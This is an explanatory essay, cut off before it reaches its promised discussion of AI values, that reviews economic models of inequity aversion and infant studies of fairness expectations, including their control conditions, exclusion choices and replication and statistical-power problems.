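# Is the Human Sense of Fairness Innate, and What Does That Imply for AI Values Learned from People?

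## What do "fairness" and "innate" mean, and how is each measured?

The sense of fairness is the mix of expectations, judgments and motives that people bring to the question of who should get what, as when siblings divide a cake or workers compare their wages. Psychologists, economists, anthropologists and biologists disagree about where it comes from. Nativists think a capacity rests on inborn content or on learning mechanisms specific to that domain, while constructivists think children build it through experience and general-purpose learning. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to "fairness" and "innate" each having several meanings, because evidence for a claim in one sense is often treated as evidence for it in another.

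### Equality, merit, need and procedure

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe paint a neighbour's fence and earn 60 dollars between them. Ana worked for three hours, Ben for two and Chloe for one. Chloe is 40 dollars short on her rent, while the other two have no money troubles. The equality rule gives each of them 20 dollars. The merit rule divides the money in proportion to contribution, so Ana gets 30, Ben 20 and Chloe 10. The need rule gives Chloe 40 and leaves 20 for the others to share. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), who study how people allocate rewards in a workplace, count merit, need and strict equality among the most common principles people appeal to.

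All of these rules belong to distributive fairness, which concerns how people divide goods, rewards or burdens. Procedural fairness concerns how they make that decision. If Ana takes the envelope and gives each person 20 dollars without consulting anyone, the result satisfies the equality rule, but Ben may still resent how she decided. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (2026), the economists Fehr and Wu describe a fair procedure as one that is consistent, impartial, transparent and respectful, and gives people a chance to be heard.

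Because the rules conflict, a choice can be fair by one and unfair by another. Someone who gives Ana more than Chloe may be playing favourites or may be rewarding work. Many experiments avoid this problem by using a windfall that the recipients have not earned and do not especially need, so merit and need give no reason to depart from equality. This makes the results easy to interpret, but much of the evidence on "fairness" is therefore evidence on the equality rule alone.

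### Expecting, judging and paying

A test of fairness may measure what people expect, what they judge to be fair, or what they will give up to make things fair, without measuring the other two. A waiter who has always seen the manager split the tips evenly will be surprised by an uneven split, even if he has no view on whether it is right. A customer who calls the uneven split unfair is making a judgment that costs her nothing. A second waiter who got too much and hands some of it back is giving up money to make the split fairer.

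The distinction matters most in studies of subjects who cannot talk. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) argue in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* that infants have an early sense of fairness, but warn that expectations and preferences need not include any feeling of obligation. Someone can expect a ball to fall without thinking that it ought to, whereas a moral principle is about what ought to happen. Surian and his colleagues concede that it is very difficult to assess whether infants have a sense of what ought to happen.

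Studies of adults face a different problem. Fehr and Wu describe a person who endorses division by merit when she is an impartial spectator but rejects it when her own money is involved. She may have switched to another rule, or she may hold the same rule but give it less weight than her own gain. Her choice alone can't show which explanation is right, and neither can most existing experiments. Unpaid answers can still be informative. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found nearly identical fairness preferences in hypothetical survey questions and an experiment with real stakes.

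### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Economists test whether people will give up money for fairness by having them divide real sums. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players were purely selfish, the responder would accept any positive amount, since a little is better than nothing, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer next to nothing.

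In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt compiled 875 offers from ultimatum game experiments in several countries. Of these, 71% gave the responder between 40 and 50% of the money, and only 3.8% gave less than 20%. Hardly anyone offered more than half, and responders often rejected low offers. Even in an Indonesian experiment with a stake worth three months' income, 57% of offers still fell between 40 and 50%.

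A proposer who makes a generous offer in the ultimatum game may care about fairness or may simply fear rejection. In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other has no say, so there is no rejection to fear. Many dictators still give something, and Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, list such gifts among the common laboratory findings that a model of pure self-interest cannot explain. Comparing the two games therefore helps to separate generosity from fear of rejection. Rejections in the ultimatum game are also informative, because the responder gives up money and gains nothing material. The responder may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or may want to punish the proposer for a mean offer.

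### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple way to put numbers on these motives. For two players, the utility of an outcome (how much a person values it) is:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, because a person can't be both behind and ahead. The number α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of receiving less than someone else, and β measures advantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of receiving more. Both are zero for a selfish person.

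If the pie is 10 dollars and the responder has α = 0.5, an offer of 2 dollars leaves her 6 dollars behind the proposer, so accepting has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, a utility of 0, so she rejects. An offer of 3 dollars leaves her 4 dollars behind, so accepting has a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and she accepts. In general, accepting a share s of a pie of size 1 has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), which is negative when s is below α/(1+2α). With α = 0.5, that threshold is a quarter of the pie, or 2.50 dollars. The threshold rises with α but never reaches 5 dollars, and nobody in the model rejects an offer of half or more.

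Only β matters for the dictator. Each dollar he gives away costs him a dollar and shrinks his lead by two, because he has one less and the other player has one more. That reduction is worth 2β dollars to him. If β is above 0.5, he gives until the split is equal. If β is below 0.5, he keeps all 10 dollars. At exactly 0.5, he is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it away.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because they thought being behind hurts more than being ahead. They also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce his own lead, which they thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars, and they thought behaviour in bargaining games suggested that some people are like this. To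 fit the ultimatum results, they assumed the mix of responders shown below. The last column applies their threshold to the 10-dollar pie.

| α | Assumed share of people | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | no positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 |

The formula treats the equal split as fair, which is reasonable for strangers who get their roles at random but much less so for Ana and Chloe. It ignores intentions, so a mean offer counts the same as an equally unequal one that arose by chance. Players in the model compare their own payoff with other people's but don't care about inequality among those others in itself, so the model doesn't cover a disinterested judge. It also predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, but many dictators in experiments give something in between.

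Selfish behaviour does not prove selfish motives. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment, run in four countries, in which nine proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. After five or six rounds the responder was getting practically everything. Their model predicts this outcome even if every proposer hates inequality, because no single proposer can bring about an equal split, and one who refuses to bid higher ends up behind anyway.

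Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt". *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that "guilt" is a poor name, because a person can dislike being ahead without believing she has wronged anyone.

### How large are α and β in real people?

Estimates vary widely between studies, so a better guide is a meta-analysis, which combines many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles. In the latest version of their paper, from December 2022, the average α is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β is 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. Their July 2022 draft, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, used only 85 estimates and reported averages of 0.426 and 0.290.

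On the 10-dollar pie, a responder with the average α would reject anything below about 2.41 dollars. A dictator with the average β would keep all 10 dollars, but that doesn't mean people in general would. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the average β is 0.315, yet 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and would split equally. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) likewise finds that a large majority of people care in some way about others' outcomes or conduct.

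How firm are the averages? The β figure looks sturdier than the α figure, for two reasons. One is that α depends heavily on the task. In games where the other player also acts, the raw mean of α is 0.63; where one person simply chooses between allocations, it is 0.12, and the median is slightly below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the idea that α, when it comes from games, partly measures a wish to repay unkindness. (β shifts the other way, from 0.11 in games to 0.31 in individual choices.)

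The other reason is publication bias, which inflates published effects when null results stay unpublished. If twenty teams test for an effect that does not exist, using the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will find it by chance. If only that team publishes, readers will see its result and not the nineteen null results. One way to check for this bias is to see whether imprecise estimates scatter evenly around the average, as they should if every result is published. The estimates of α do not, because imprecise negative ones are missing. Correcting for this lowers α to 0.340 and raises β to 0.400. Also dropping the estimates whose margins of error Nunnari and Pozzi had to approximate lowers α to 0.192, which is still above zero, and hardly changes β. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that some of the games cannot produce a negative α, so the gap need not mean that anyone left results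 unpublished, and they see no compelling evidence of publication bias.

Estimates of α (the dislike of having less) and β (the dislike of having more) hardly correlate across studies (0.04), which is a good reason to treat the two as separate traits. About three quarters of the studies used college students, and nearly all took place in Europe or the United States. The averages therefore mostly describe WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations, which also supply most research subjects in psychology.

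### Five things that "innate" can mean

Philosophers have proposed more than two dozen definitions of innateness. Five matter for fairness: present at birth, universal, developing reliably without teaching, not learned, and domain-specific. These are easy to confuse. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes one diagnosis that the concept of innateness is deeply muddled because it combines properties that should be kept separate.

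The most literal sense of "innate" is "present at birth", which is also the least useful. Teeth appear months after birth and beards more than a decade after, though nobody learns to grow either. Lancaster University's *Innate (1)*, a short reference entry, classes two mental tendencies as innate even though infants attend to faces early and to where someone is pointing only months later. An infection caught in the womb may be present at birth, but nobody would call it innate.

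Children everywhere learn from experience that fire hurts, so a belief can be universal and develop reliably without teaching, yet still be learned. A scar is not learned, but it is not innate either. Domain-specificity is also compatible with learning. Many young songbirds, for example, learn their song by copying adults, using a mechanism that serves little besides song. A nativist about fairness can similarly say that children learn the local rules of division with equipment that evolved for that purpose. The encyclopedia's list of diagnoses includes the suggestion that many disputes over innateness are really about whether people acquire a trait through special-purpose or general-purpose learning.

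A four-month-old who reacts to an unequal division has had four months of experience, so the reaction does not show that anything was present at birth. If every society has rules for sharing food, that is consistent with nativism, but also with the constructivist view that every society faces the same problem and children everywhere learn from it. Differences between societies do not refute nativism, just as local dialects among songbirds do not refute a special mechanism for song.

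Heritability, which is none of the five, is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Having two legs is about as innate as a trait can be, but the heritability of leg number is low because nearly all humans grow two legs and most exceptions are due to accidents or illness. Conversely, if a country refused to teach red-haired children to read, literacy there would be partly heritable, because genes for hair colour would predict it, even though every reader learned to read at school. *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* argues that being genetically caused is neither sufficient nor necessary for being innate, and the literacy example shows why it is not sufficient. *Innate Ideas, Nativism* stresses that nativism is a theory of what the species has in common, not of why individuals differ. Twin studies estimate heritability,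 so they bear on the differences between individuals.

### How researchers test infants, and how they guard against error

Infants cannot play the ultimatum game, so researchers measure how long they look at equal and unequal distributions. In a looking-time study, an infant might watch a cartoon animal hand out strawberries to two others, equally in one scene and unequally in another. Researchers take longer looking at the unequal scene as a sign that it violated the infant's expectations. Because the infant may be reacting to something simpler, such as the lopsided picture, researchers add control conditions. Surian and colleagues describe some in which lifeless objects replace the recipients, and others in which the experimenter only reveals unequal amounts that were already there. If infants look longer only when somebody distributes the items and somebody receives them, the lopsided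 picture cannot fully explain their reaction.

In a manual-choice study, an infant watches one character divide things equally and another divide them unequally, then can reach for either one. Researchers treat the reach as a preference. Reaching is closer to a judgment than looking longer is, though an infant might also choose the fair character because that character seems more likely to give it a treat. Neither manual choice nor looking time requires the infant to give anything up.

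Both methods also require the researcher to make many small decisions, such as when a look has ended or which fussy infants to exclude. Researchers who make these decisions after seeing the data can unintentionally favour the result they hope for. Preregistration is the standard remedy for this problem, though it can't fix a badly designed test. Before collecting data, researchers put their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis on record so that others can spot later changes.

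Language models, the AI systems that produce text, acquire their behaviour in quite different stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. Post-training then shapes its behaviour through further training on examples, feedback or rewards.

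## Do infants expect and prefer fair division?

Young children tend to be selfish when asked to divide goods between themselves and someone else. Meristo, Strid and Surian (2016), in *Preverbal infants' ability to encode the outcome of distributive actions*, cite work in which most three- and four-year-olds favoured themselves and most seven- and eight-year-olds preferred an equal split. But a child who keeps the bigger share may still notice an unfair split between two other people, so these findings don't establish that children acquire fairness late. Infant researchers therefore test infants, who gain nothing from either split, by having them watch someone divide things between two others.

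### Crackers, milk and stickers

Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, showed films to 47 infants. In one, two people pushed their plates towards an actor who had four crackers, and a black screen hid how many each person got. The infants then saw still pictures of two possible results, either two crackers each or three and one. The other film used milk, with either 5 ounces each or 8 and 2. On average the infants looked at the unequal results for 10.6 seconds and at the equal ones for 8.1. There was no such difference when the same plates and glasses appeared without any people.

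Schmidt and Sommerville also controlled for the actor's movements. The movement towards the person who would get more in the unequal result lasted 15% longer than the other movement. An infant who followed only the movements should therefore have found the equal result more surprising.

The same infants then took part in a sharing task. Each chose one of two toys, an experimenter also handed over the other, and a stranger asked for one. Of 38 infants, 12 gave the toy they had chosen, 14 gave the other toy and 12 gave nothing. Eleven of the 12 who gave their chosen toy had looked longer at the unequal result, compared with two of the 14 who gave the other toy. Schmidt and Sommerville argue that this link supports the looking measure, because an infant who merely liked lopsided pictures would have no reason to be more generous.

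The link also raises a puzzle, because 12 of the 14 less generous infants looked longer at the *equal* result, which is usually taken to mean that they expected an unequal one. Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that these infants were attending to the physical aspects of the scene. Across all 38 infants, 21 looked longer at the unequal result and 17 at the equal one, a nearly even split that the group average doesn't show.

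Also in 2011, Geraci and Surian published a study in which infants watched cartoon animals hand out items and then reached for one of the animals. One animal, such as a bear, gave one item to each of two recipients, and another, such as a lion, gave both items to the same recipient. The 16-month-olds reached for the fair animal more often than for the unfair one. Infants of about 10 months chose at random.

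Renée Baillargeon's laboratory at the University of Illinois showed sixteen 19-month-olds live scenes with two giraffe puppets. The puppets cheered when a woman arrived with two toys or cookies. She then put one item in front of each giraffe or both in front of the same one. The infants looked at the unequal result for an average of 19.5 seconds and at the equal one for 13.4 seconds.

The laboratory also tested whether infants expect equality when the recipients have done unequal work. A woman promised two others a sticker each if they put away a pile of toys. In one version both did so, and in the other, one did all the work while the other played. In both versions, the woman then gave each of them a sticker. The 21-month-olds looked for an average of 30 seconds when both had worked and 58 seconds when only one had. Unequal rewards cannot explain the difference, because the stickers were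 always equal. Surprise at the idler cannot explain it either, because the difference disappeared when the woman could not see who had worked. Surian and colleagues count this as evidence that toddlers expect rewards to depend on merit.

The University of Auckland's *Infants as young as 17 months expect fairness and equity* (2018) describes Ying Wang and Annette Henderson's work with 84 infants. Two puppets worked together to reach a bowl of sweets and then divided them. The infants expected each partner to take what it deserved.

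### What the control conditions rule out

To check that infants were not just reacting to a lopsided picture, the Illinois laboratory repeated the experiment with motionless, silent giraffes. The woman made the same movements and the cookies ended up in the same places, but the infants no longer looked longer at the unequal result. Their longer looking in the main experiment therefore depended on the recipients seeming alive.

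Infants might also expect similar creatures to have similar things regardless of how they got them, just as they might expect two identical giraffes to have the same number of legs. That expectation would not be about fairness. In another control, the giraffes were lively, but the cookies were already on their mats under covers, which the woman simply lifted. Again the infants looked at the equal and unequal results for about the same time. They reacted to unequal amounts only when somebody had handed out the cookies.

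A woman who gives both cookies to one giraffe also ignores the other, so infants may be reacting to the snub rather than to the unequal division. Meristo, Strid and Surian tested this possibility with a cartoon for 10-month-olds. The distributor made the same trips to the recipients as in the main experiment but carried nothing. If the infants had expected it to visit both recipients, they should have looked longer when it visited the same one twice, and they did not.

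### Do infants expect equality in their first year?

Initial evidence suggested that infants begin to look longer at unequal splits early in their second year. Sommerville and colleagues (2013) found this effect at 15 months but not at 12. Ziv and Sommerville (2017), in *Developmental Differences in Infants' Fairness Expectations From 6 to 15 Months*, then tested 150 infants with four items, split 3:1 or 2:2. The 6- and 9-month-olds looked equally long at both splits. The effect emerged between 6 and 12 months, and around that time infants who had begun to share things in everyday life were more likely to show it. At 12 to 15 months, infants with older siblings looked longer at the 3:1 split, while those without siblings did not.

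Meristo, Strid and Surian had meanwhile reported a positive result at 10 months, using two strawberries and a 2:0 split. Their 16 infants looked at the unequal result for 11.0 seconds and at the equal one for 6.9, and 13 of the 16 looked longer at the unequal one. But every infant saw both results, and the order had a large effect. Those who saw the unequal result first looked at it for 14.6 seconds and at the equal one for 5.6, while those who saw the equal result first looked at each for about 8 seconds. Meristo, Strid and Surian conclude that the infants were partly losing interest as the session went on. Comparing only the first result each infant saw avoids this problem. The eight infants who saw the unequal result first looked at it for 14.6 seconds, and the eight who saw the equal result first looked at it for 8.2.

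The two studies differed in the infants' ages and the splits they saw. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019) set out a hypothesis for each difference. The shift hypothesis is that infants learn to expect equal division at around 10 months, largely by seeing how the people around them divide things. If so, younger infants should fail even with the simplest display, and infants with siblings should learn sooner. The continuity hypothesis is that the expectation is present very early, but infants can at first apply it only to simple cases. In that case, infants well under 10 months should react to a 2:0 split but not yet to a 3:1 split.

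Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues ran four experiments with 40 infants each. A woman divided plastic cookies between two puppets. Each infant saw only one division, so viewing order could not affect the results. In one version, she first put the cookies on two placemats and then slid one mat to each puppet, so her actions toward both puppets were the same whatever the split. Each looking time in the table is an average over ten infants.

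| Age and display | Unequal split (seconds) | Equal split (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, two cookies, lively puppets | 23.0 | 14.1 |
| 9 months, two cookies, motionless puppets | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| 9 months, woman lifts covers from empty mats, then hands out two cookies | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| 9 months, woman lifts covers to reveal two cookies | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| 9 months, two cookies on sliding mats | 22.8 | 15.4 |
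| 9 months, four cookies on sliding mats (3:1 or 2:2) | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| 4 months, two cookies, lively puppets | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| 4 months, two cookies, motionless puppets | 16.0 | 15.6 |

The continuity hypothesis predicts this pattern. Having older siblings made no detectable difference either. Across the first three experiments, 30 of the nine-month-olds who saw lively puppets receive two cookies had older siblings and 30 did not, and both groups looked longer at the 2:0 split.

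The differences are very large for infant research, and they depend heavily on which infants the analysis includes. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues left out infants who looked for the full 45 seconds allowed, assuming they needed more time to make sense of the scene. The nine-month-olds who reached the limit had also looked unusually long at the introductory scene, which is consistent with that assumption. They also left out extreme outliers, and both exclusions are common practice. But in the conditions where the woman handed out two cookies to lively puppets, the exclusions removed 17 infants who had looked for a long time at the equal split and only one who had looked for a long time at the unequal split.

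If the infants who reached the limit are put back in at 45 seconds each, the nine-month-olds' average for the equal split rises from 14.7 to 20.4 seconds, while their average for the unequal split rises only from 22.8 to 23.5. At four months, the average for the equal split rises from 12.0 to 21.4, against 25.1 for the unequal split. The average for the unequal split is still higher at both ages, but the differences shrink by more than half. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues report that the nine-month result holds with the outliers put back in, but there were fewer outliers than infants who reached the limit. The four-month result in particular is better treated as promising than as established.

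### Equal shares, or something for everyone?

Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues offer three explanations for why nine-month-olds notice a 2:0 split but miss a 3:1 split. Four items may be too many for young infants to keep track of. Infants may register only whether each recipient got anything, not how much. Or they may notice differences in amount only when these are big. Testing other splits could help decide between these explanations. Infants who can't keep track of four items should also miss a 4:0 split, whereas those who register only whether each recipient got anything should notice it. If infants noticed a 7:1 split, that would favour the third explanation.

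The second explanation weakens the claim that these infants expect equality. In the displays that produced longer looking at 4, 9 and 10 months, one recipient got nothing. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, note that researchers dispute whether such results show sensitivity to fairness or to social exclusion. The cartoon without strawberries and the sliding mats are good evidence against exclusion if it means ignoring somebody, but not if it means leaving somebody with nothing. An infant who expects everyone to get something will react to a 2:0 split the same way as one who expects equal shares.

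Reactions to 3:1 splits are therefore the better evidence for the equality rule, and they start at around 12 to 15 months. By then, infants have seen people hand out food many times. This does not prove the shift hypothesis, because infants might expect equal shares earlier but lack the counting skills to show it. Still, the age at which infants demonstrably expect equal shares is later than the headline figure of four months.

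Evidence about infants' social lives has not settled whether experience shapes their expectations of fairness. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, showed 54 Swedish 18-month-olds a cartoon mouse delivering four bananas to two monkeys, then showed them the 3:1 and 2:2 divisions side by side. Thirty-five of the toddlers (65%) looked longer at the unequal one. Having siblings made no significant difference, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction to Ziv and Sommerville's finding. How much parents talked about thoughts, wishes and feelings made no difference either.

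Toddlers who went to preschool showed a stronger preference for looking at the unequal result. On a scale from −1 (looking only at the equal result) to +1 (looking only at the unequal one), they averaged 0.31, compared with 0.08 for the others. But only 12 of the toddlers attended preschool, and their parents had chosen to send them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even a solid preschool effect would be weak evidence against the continuity hypothesis, which also says that experience widens the range of cases infants can handle.

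### Do infants prefer fair distributors?

Manual-choice studies of infants in their second year have produced fairly consistent results. Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville (2018), in *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, found that 13- and 17-month-olds were more likely to take a toy from someone who had divided six items 3:3 than from someone who had divided them 5:1. Both recipients got something in each case, so the infants were not merely avoiding someone who had given a recipient nothing.

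In Geraci and Surian's 2011 study, 10-month-olds chose at random, which suggested that infants lack this preference in their first year. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suspect that the task was too complicated. It involved five kinds of animal, including a chicken that brought the items and then watched, and young infants may have lost track of who did what. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues predicted that infants would succeed with a simpler set of characters.

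Later experiments did find preferences in younger infants. In *Infants' intention-based evaluations of distributive actions*, Geraci, Simion and Surian (2022) showed nine-month-olds two distributors that failed to deliver anything. One tried to reach each of two recipients in turn, and the other tried to reach the same recipient each time. Nobody received anything, so the results could not explain a preference. The infants looked more at the distributor that had tried to give to both, and reached for it more often. Geraci, Simion and Surian concluded from further experiments that neither features of the display nor the mere fact of approaching both recipients explained the preference.

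Geraci and Surian (2023), in *Intention-based evaluations of distributive actions by 4-month-olds*, reported that four-month-olds also preferred to look at the distributor who had tried to be fair. In another of their experiments, four-month-olds watched the failed attempts and looked longer at the fair ones. Geraci and Surian conclude that infants this young take intentions into account and like to watch fair distributors. But a liking for fair distributors doesn't explain why four-month-olds in the cookie experiment looked longer at the unequal split. That result would make sense if they expect fairness and look longer at whatever violates their expectations, but then they should also have looked longer at the unfair attempts.

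It may be possible to reconcile these results. An attempt is different from a completed division, and an infant might be surprised that a well-meaning distributor fails. But this kind of explanation is much more convincing when researchers propose it before seeing the data.

### Praise, reward and punishment

Adults expect fair and unfair behaviour to have consequences for the person responsible, and several experiments test whether infants do too. In one that Surian and colleagues review, 15-month-olds saw a fair and an unfair distributor side by side while a voice praised someone ("She's a good girl!") or told someone off. The infants looked longer at the unfair distributor when they heard praise, but equally at both when they heard a telling-off. At 13 months, infants who heard a telling-off looked longer at the unfair distributor.

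The 15-month-olds may have been puzzled that someone would praise the unfair distributor, while the 13-month-olds may have been matching the scolding to the person who deserved it. Longer looking is a sign of a mismatch in the first explanation but of a match in the second. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suggest that the older infants tended to look longer at a person who did not fit the words, and also to watch the unfair distributor out of wariness. Both tendencies would draw their gaze to the unfair distributor after praise, but after a scolding the first would draw it to the fair distributor instead, so the two would cancel out.

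Experiments on reward and punishment have the same difficulty. Geraci and Surian (2023), in *Preverbal infants' reactions to third-party punishments and rewards*, found that nine-month-olds looked longer when a bystander hit a fair distributor than when it hit an unfair one, and also looked longer when the bystander rewarded the unfair distributor. This fits an expectation that people reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour. But in an earlier experiment, 10-month-olds looked longer when someone punished the unfair distributor. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid take that result, too, as a sign that infants expect people to punish the unfair.

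Looking time can't do much to test a conclusion if longer looking at the expected punishment and longer looking at the unexpected one both count as support for it. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid themselves warn that infants sometimes look longer at what they expect in social and moral scenes. Wariness is a simpler explanation of the earlier result. The punisher in that experiment was a newcomer who had not seen the division, and infants also looked longer when such a newcomer *rewarded* the unfair distributor. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues point out that infants may have had no idea what the newcomer would do and watched whenever the newcomer went near the unfair distributor.

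Wariness can't explain all of these findings. In another experiment with 10-month-olds, a bystander rewarded one of the distributors. If the bystander had watched the division, the infants looked longer when it rewarded the unfair distributor. If a barrier had blocked its view, they looked equally long whichever distributor it rewarded. Since the unfair distributor was equally unfair in both cases, the infants seem to have taken into account what the bystander knew. Wariness can't easily account for the nine-month-olds' response either, since they looked longer when the bystander hit the fair distributor.

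### Does expecting equality mean thinking it is owed?

Infants may expect equal division without any sense that people ought to divide things equally. If their parents and siblings mostly hand out equal portions, they may simply have learned what usually happens. The tests with motionless puppets and covers do not rule this out, because infants could also learn that people divide things equally among living recipients but not among toys.

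Some evidence suggests that infants predict how people will behave even when the behaviour isn't fair. Surian and colleagues cite experiments in which toddlers expected a distributor to favour its own group when there was too little for everyone, and looked longer when a distributor favoured a subordinate over a dominant individual. Meristo and Zeidler found in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* (2022) that Swedish and Kenyan infants react differently to unequal splits, which also fits the idea that infants learn what is usual around them.

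Nativists can reply that infants link unfairness with blame and correction, which a mere break in a pattern would not warrant. In the best example from Surian and colleagues' review, one member of a group took more than its share, and 17-month-olds expected a leader, but not an ordinary member, to correct this. That looks more like recognising a wrong than noticing an unusual number of toys. But it is still an expectation about what a leader will do, and Surian and colleagues consider the evidence from rewards and punishments only weak support for a sense of obligation. People also punish out of dislike or to control others' behaviour.

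Zeng and colleagues tested whether infants' expectations depend on the distributor's character. They preregistered two experiments with infants aged 12 to 24 months, 160 in the first and 96 in the second, and ran the first over video calls to the infants' homes. In a cartoon, an aggressor hit and chased a victim, and either a protector stepped in or a bystander kept out of the way. One of these characters then divided four strawberries between two newcomers, either 2:2 or 3:1. The infants expected protectors and victims to divide equally but showed no significant expectation about bystanders. They expected aggressors to divide unequally in the first experiment but showed no significant expectation in the second.

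An infant who had learned only that people generally divide things equally should have expected every character to do so. These infants seem to have connected fair division with other good behaviour, which is closer to how adults think about morality. They may still have learned the connection by noticing that people who are kind in one way tend to be kind in others. In an exploratory analysis of the second experiment, infants with siblings and daycare experience distinguished more sharply between the characters.

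## Have the infant findings held up when repeated?

Most experiments on infant fairness tested a few dozen infants at most, and a handful of laboratories ran nearly all of them. Results like these can look convincing and still fail to replicate. The most thoroughly tested finding about infants' moral preferences concerns helping, not fairness, but it comes from a method that the fairness studies also use.

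### The helper and the hinderer

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes that kept trying and failing to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape, such as a triangle, pushed the circle up, and in another a third shape, such as a square, pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either shape, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the one that had helped.

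Later researchers also had infants reach for one of two characters, this time to compare fair and unfair distributors. In the hill story, however, nobody divides anything, and an infant who likes helpers may not care about equal shares. A failure to repeat the hill result would therefore be a reason to doubt that reaching for a character reliably shows moral preference, but it would not refute the claim that infants have a sense of fairness.

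An early challenge concerned the climber's bouncing, which happened after it reached the top but not after the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that infants may see bouncing as a sign of happiness and like whichever character they associate with it. Scarf and colleagues had tested this idea in 2012 by making the climber bounce at the bottom instead, and infants then chose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's climber had not looked as if it wanted to reach the top. When its eyes pointed uphill and its movements showed effort, infants again chose the helper. Margoni and Surian, in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, accept that reply but list five other studies that found no preference for the helper.

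### Two infants in three

Margoni and Surian pooled 61 results from 26 published and unpublished reports, covering 1,244 infants and toddlers aged 4 to 32 months. The children chose between a prosocial character (one that helped, gave or divided fairly) and an antisocial one, or chose which of the two to help. On average, 68% favoured the prosocial character. The figure was 77% for giving and taking, 69% for fair and unfair division, and 63% for helping and hindering. Older children were no more likely than younger ones to favour the prosocial character.

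Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the pool. Margoni and Surian applied a standard correction, which fills such a gap by adding mirror images of the unusually strong results. It added 11 results and lowered the average across all scenarios to 64%, with a 95% range of 60 to 69%. They did not correct the scenarios separately, so the 69% for fairness, based on only 12 results, is uncorrected.

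Results also differed by laboratory. Hamlin and her collaborators produced 30 of the 61 results, and on average 71% of infants in their studies chose the prosocial character, compared with 64% elsewhere. That gap could be due to chance, but the difference was statistically significant once Margoni and Surian excluded the fairness studies, none of which Hamlin's group had run. Her group may have had better displays or more skill at testing infants, or its results may have been inflated.

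Another warning sign was the number of results that only just reached significance. Twenty-four of the results came from groups of 16 infants, and in eight of those groups, exactly 12 infants chose the prosocial character. Twelve is the smallest number that is significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for a preference only in the predicted direction. This could mean that researchers left less successful studies unpublished. But if 71% of infants really had the preference, we would expect about five of the 24 groups to have exactly 12 anyway, so eight is not very surprising. Margoni and Surian also found that the 24 results, taken together, did not fit a single underlying rate of 71%. Unpublished failures could explain that, but so could real differences between the scenarios.

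Later updates disagree about the size of the preference. Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, added studies up to 2023 and estimated that 58% of infants choose the prosocial character in manual tasks. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* gives 64%, based on 181 results from 4,036 infants, and also includes studies of which character infants prefer to look at. Its analysis detected no publication bias but found smaller effects in larger studies. Publication bias would produce that pattern, but so would less effective displays in the larger studies.

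### What 16 infants can show

Suppose that 64% of infants truly prefer the helper. In a study of 16, about ten should choose it, but ten out of 16 is also a common result when infants choose at random. To reach significance in the usual two-sided test, which allows for a preference in either direction, at least 13 must choose the helper. The probability that exactly k infants do so is:

C(16, k) × 0.64^k × 0.36^(16 − k)

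Here C(16, k) is the number of ways to pick k infants out of 16. The formula gives 7.9% for 13 infants, 3.0% for 14, 0.7% for 15 and 0.1% for all 16. The total, about 12%, is the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real preference. A one-tailed test needs only 12 of the 16 infants to show the preference, which raises the power to about 26%.

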